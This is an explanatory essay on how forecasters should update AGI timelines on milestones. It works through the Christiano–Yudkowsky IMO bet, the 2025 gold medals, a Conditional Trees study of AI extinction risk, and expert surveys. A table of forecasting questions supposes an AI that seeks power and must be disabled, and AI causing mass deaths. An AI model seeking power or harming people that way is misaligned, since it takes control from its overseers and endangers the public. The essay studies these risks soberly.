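The best-documented example concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's strongest secondary-school students. In November 2021, Christiano debated the pace of AI progress with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expected more abrupt change. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before the contest would be able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano published both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022 and stated how a gold medal would change his views.

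| Christiano's belief | Before | If an AI won gold | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Hard takeoff (a sudden, very rapid rise in AI capability) | 30% | 50% | 2.3 |

He did not say what he would believe if no AI won gold, but his figures imply a probability of transformative AI by 2040 of (25% − 8% × 40%)/92%, or 23.7%. Four years without a gold medal would therefore have lowered his estimate by little more than one percentage point, because he already expected none.

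Christiano also offered Yudkowsky one "bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold, because Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability, and a factor of two is one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano first suggested that after a gold medal, someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable, given how little time either had spent on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. Yudkowsky does not say in the post how a gold medal would change his own dates.

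Christiano also listed reasons for caution in advance. A silver or bronze medal would not change his mind, and a gold won without solving the hardest problems would change it less than a gold that included them. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about extrapolating trends, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and about crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

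A commenter who had won an Olympiad silver medal and served on the jury of a similar contest thought that existing software could probably solve most of the geometry problems. In a year with a favourable set of problems, a system might then win gold without coming close to solving the hardest one. Christiano found this plausible. He gave an 8% chance of a system winning gold and a 4% chance of one solving the hardest problem.

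Other people started with much higher expectations. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, one trader reported betting the price of an Olympiad gold down from 58% to 40%, which was still five times Christiano's figure. A gold medal would surprise these traders much less than it would surprise him.

### The gold medals of 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked under contest conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score, which came to 35 points out of 42. OpenAI also said that the model relied on general-purpose techniques and was not built for the Olympiad, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*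 called the most impressive part.

The bet took months to settle. Traders on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether a new model's success on the 2024 problems would count. They also disagreed about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year, since Yudkowsky had once used the later date. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 Olympiad now counted and that the system had to exist before it. He later confirmed the result, and the market resolved in December. Neither man gave a new probability for 2040 in the discussion under the original post, where one reader said they had lost track of which models of AI progress the disagreement had been about.

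Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had included so many problems at 25 or below. AI systems had already solved harder problems, including one rated 40 in 2024 and one rated 30 in May 2025. But Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, because they had one attempt and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

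This is partly an argument from bad luck, but Epoch AI had published its expectations a few weeks earlier, so it did not invent a standard afterwards to explain the result away. The argument also matches Christiano's terms. By his definition, the hardest problem of 2025 was the sixth, which neither model solved, so the result called for a smaller update than the one to 40%.

The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Simon Willison quoted on his blog, also urged caution. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research in mathematics takes months or years. METR's measurements for software tasks were already approaching an hour and a half, so a forecaster who followed them had another reason not to be very surprised.

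Epoch AI and Christiano were measuring against different starting points, though. Compared with what AI systems could do in June 2025, the medals added little. Compared with what Christiano expected in February 2022, they were an event he had given an 8% chance. Most of the update was therefore due before the contest, as the medal became more likely. Some months earlier, traders on the market were buying at about 82%. Applying Christiano's conditionals to that price gives

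0.82 × 40% + 0.18 × 23.7% = 37%.

On these illustrative figures, 12 of the 15 percentage points between 25% and 40% were already warranted before the Olympiad began, and the announcements justified only the last three.

### Choosing milestones that would matter

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the Olympiad because they disagreed about it. Christiano thought other questions would reveal more about AI progress, but the two could not find one they disagreed on. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions systematically. Their study for the Forecasting Research Institute was about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, not the date of AGI, but the method would work for either.

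Between May 2022 and October 2023, interviewers spent about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. Participants gave their probability of extinction, named the events that would change it most, and said what their probability would be if each event happened. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. By default, participants did this for three successive dates before 2100. The interviewers began with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these dates did not suit people who expected fast progress in AI, so the interviewers soon asked participants to propose their own. They did not ask how likely each event was, and later thought they should have.

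The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and 13 of the questions then went into a longer survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters answered all 13, and 11 experts each answered a few chosen at random.

The study scored a question by how much its answer should reduce a forecaster's uncertainty, on average. Let p be the present probability of the outcome and q the probability after learning the answer. The value of that answer, in bits, is

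q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The score is the average of this value over "yes" and "no", weighted by each answer's probability and expressed as a percentage of the highest score possible for that p. For the forecaster at the start of this section, the milestone scores 9.3%. A milestone that has a 2% chance of happening and would raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 90% scores 4.7%. The Olympiad gold scores 0.8% on Christiano's numbers, because he thought it unlikely.

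| Question | Superforecasters' average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years until 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% |
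| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms: solving the alignment of superintelligence | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on at most eight people. Some of the averages depend heavily on one person's strong opinion, and for every question at least one respondent learned little or nothing from the answer.

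The two groups also disagreed about which questions matter. A popular question about AI reaching parity with human intelligence scored 4.19% among the experts, the third highest, and 0.14% among the superforecasters, the second lowest. The experts' initial estimates of extinction risk from AI averaged about 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The same milestone can be stronger evidence for one forecaster than for another, so both have to state their own conditional probabilities before they can learn from it.

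Even skilled forecasters found conditional probabilities hard to estimate. Many first gave answers implying that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction overall, the same mistake as putting AGI at 60% in the opening example. The survey checked for this and asked them to revise.

In August 2024 the institute posted the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators on Metaculus. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) also collects forecasts of the probability of extinction given each indicator. McCaslin and colleagues proposed asking participants for new forecasts once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they update as they said they would.

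### How well people forecast milestones

A conditional forecast also needs a good estimate of the milestone's own probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* compared researchers' predictions with events up to the start of 2022. The 2016 respondents expected about 3.9 of the listed milestones by then (95% interval 1 to 7), and two happened. The 2019 respondents expected 1.65, and one happened. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, which can be earlier than when it is publicly achieved.

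The two milestones that did happen came sooner than most respondents expected. In 2016 they gave even odds that AI would match people across a set of Atari video games by late 2033, but it did so in March 2020. AI beat top players at poker about two years before their median date. The full count suggests that the researchers were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, but someone who looked only at achieved milestones would conclude that they were too cautious.

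Later benchmark forecasts mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's Olympiad result, predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. An assessment of professional forecasts for the same benchmark, linked by a trader on the Olympiad market's page, found that one year of progress had been far faster than predicted. These are well-known surprises rather than a complete tally, so they cannot show how often forecasters are too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

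### When AGI dates ignored the milestones

Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the researchers' median dates moved earlier for 13 of 18 milestones. The date for a bestselling novel written by AI moved from 2059 to 2034, but the date for human-level machine intelligence hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, the date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, though a shift that size could be due to chance in so small a group. Respondents had concluded that the novel was easier than they had thought, but they didn't expect human-level AI any sooner. In 2016 they expected to wait about as long for the novel as for human-level AI, and by 2019 they expected to wait 2.7 times as long for human-level AI.

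The median was still 2060 in a 2022 survey. A year later it had fallen 13 years to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour had moved from 2164 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that wording alone can shift such dates by ten to fifteen years, so these changes are informative only if both surveys worded the question the same way. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) also raised its estimates, partly because some members now gave less weight to priors like Davidson's and partly because they had used the new systems.

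On Metaculus, by contrast, the date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, while benchmark scores kept rising.

Forecasters may have already expected the milestones, decided that they were weaker evidence than they had thought, or failed to follow their own conditionals. The opening example shows how to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the forecaster's probability for the milestone rises from 40% to 90% shortly before the outcome is known. If the conditionals are still 35% with the milestone and 10% without it, the forecast for AGI by 2036 should already be 32.5%. The milestone adds only 2.5 points when it arrives, and an observer who saw only that last step would wrongly conclude that the milestone hardly mattered.

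If the forecast is still 20% at that point, someone should ask the forecaster for the conditionals again. If the answers are now 21% with the milestone and 11% without it, the forecaster is coherent and has decided that the milestone is weak evidence. They should have a reason for the change, such as Epoch AI's point about the difficulty of the problems. If the answers are still 35% and 10%, the forecaster is contradicting the 20% forecast.

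This test needs three numbers from the same people at several dates: the milestone's probability and the two conditional probabilities. The surveys asked about milestones and about human-level AI, but not about one given the other. The 2019 survey found no significant correlation between respondents' dates for the two, which suggests that many did not connect them, although each person forecast only three milestones. The long period without change, followed by a 13-year jump, fits respondents who had ignored a series of small signs and then caught up. It also fits respondents who thought that poker and Atari were weak evidence about human-level AI and that the language models of 2023 were strong evidence.

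The change on Metaculus is harder to explain. If forecasters had already expected the benchmark gains, the date should not have moved. It should move later only if progress fell short of their expectations, as it did for Greenblatt in 2025, or if time passed without the event. The question's terms may also matter. A single system must pass a list of specific tests, including a particular form of Turing test and an old video game, and higher scores on other tests do not mean that anyone has tried these. The people forecasting also change from year to year. Metaculus could check how much this turnover matters by publishing how the date moved among those who forecast in both years.

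*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments agree on triggers for reassessing their plans. One would be AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, which it says would require revising the assumptions behind longer timelines, though it does not say by how much. In Greenblatt's tests in April 2026, AI systems did months of useful work on projects that would take people years. Whether this already meets the trigger depends on whether the system has to finish the project. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet had similar gaps in its wording, but Christiano had written down his probabilities, and there was someone to rule on what counted.
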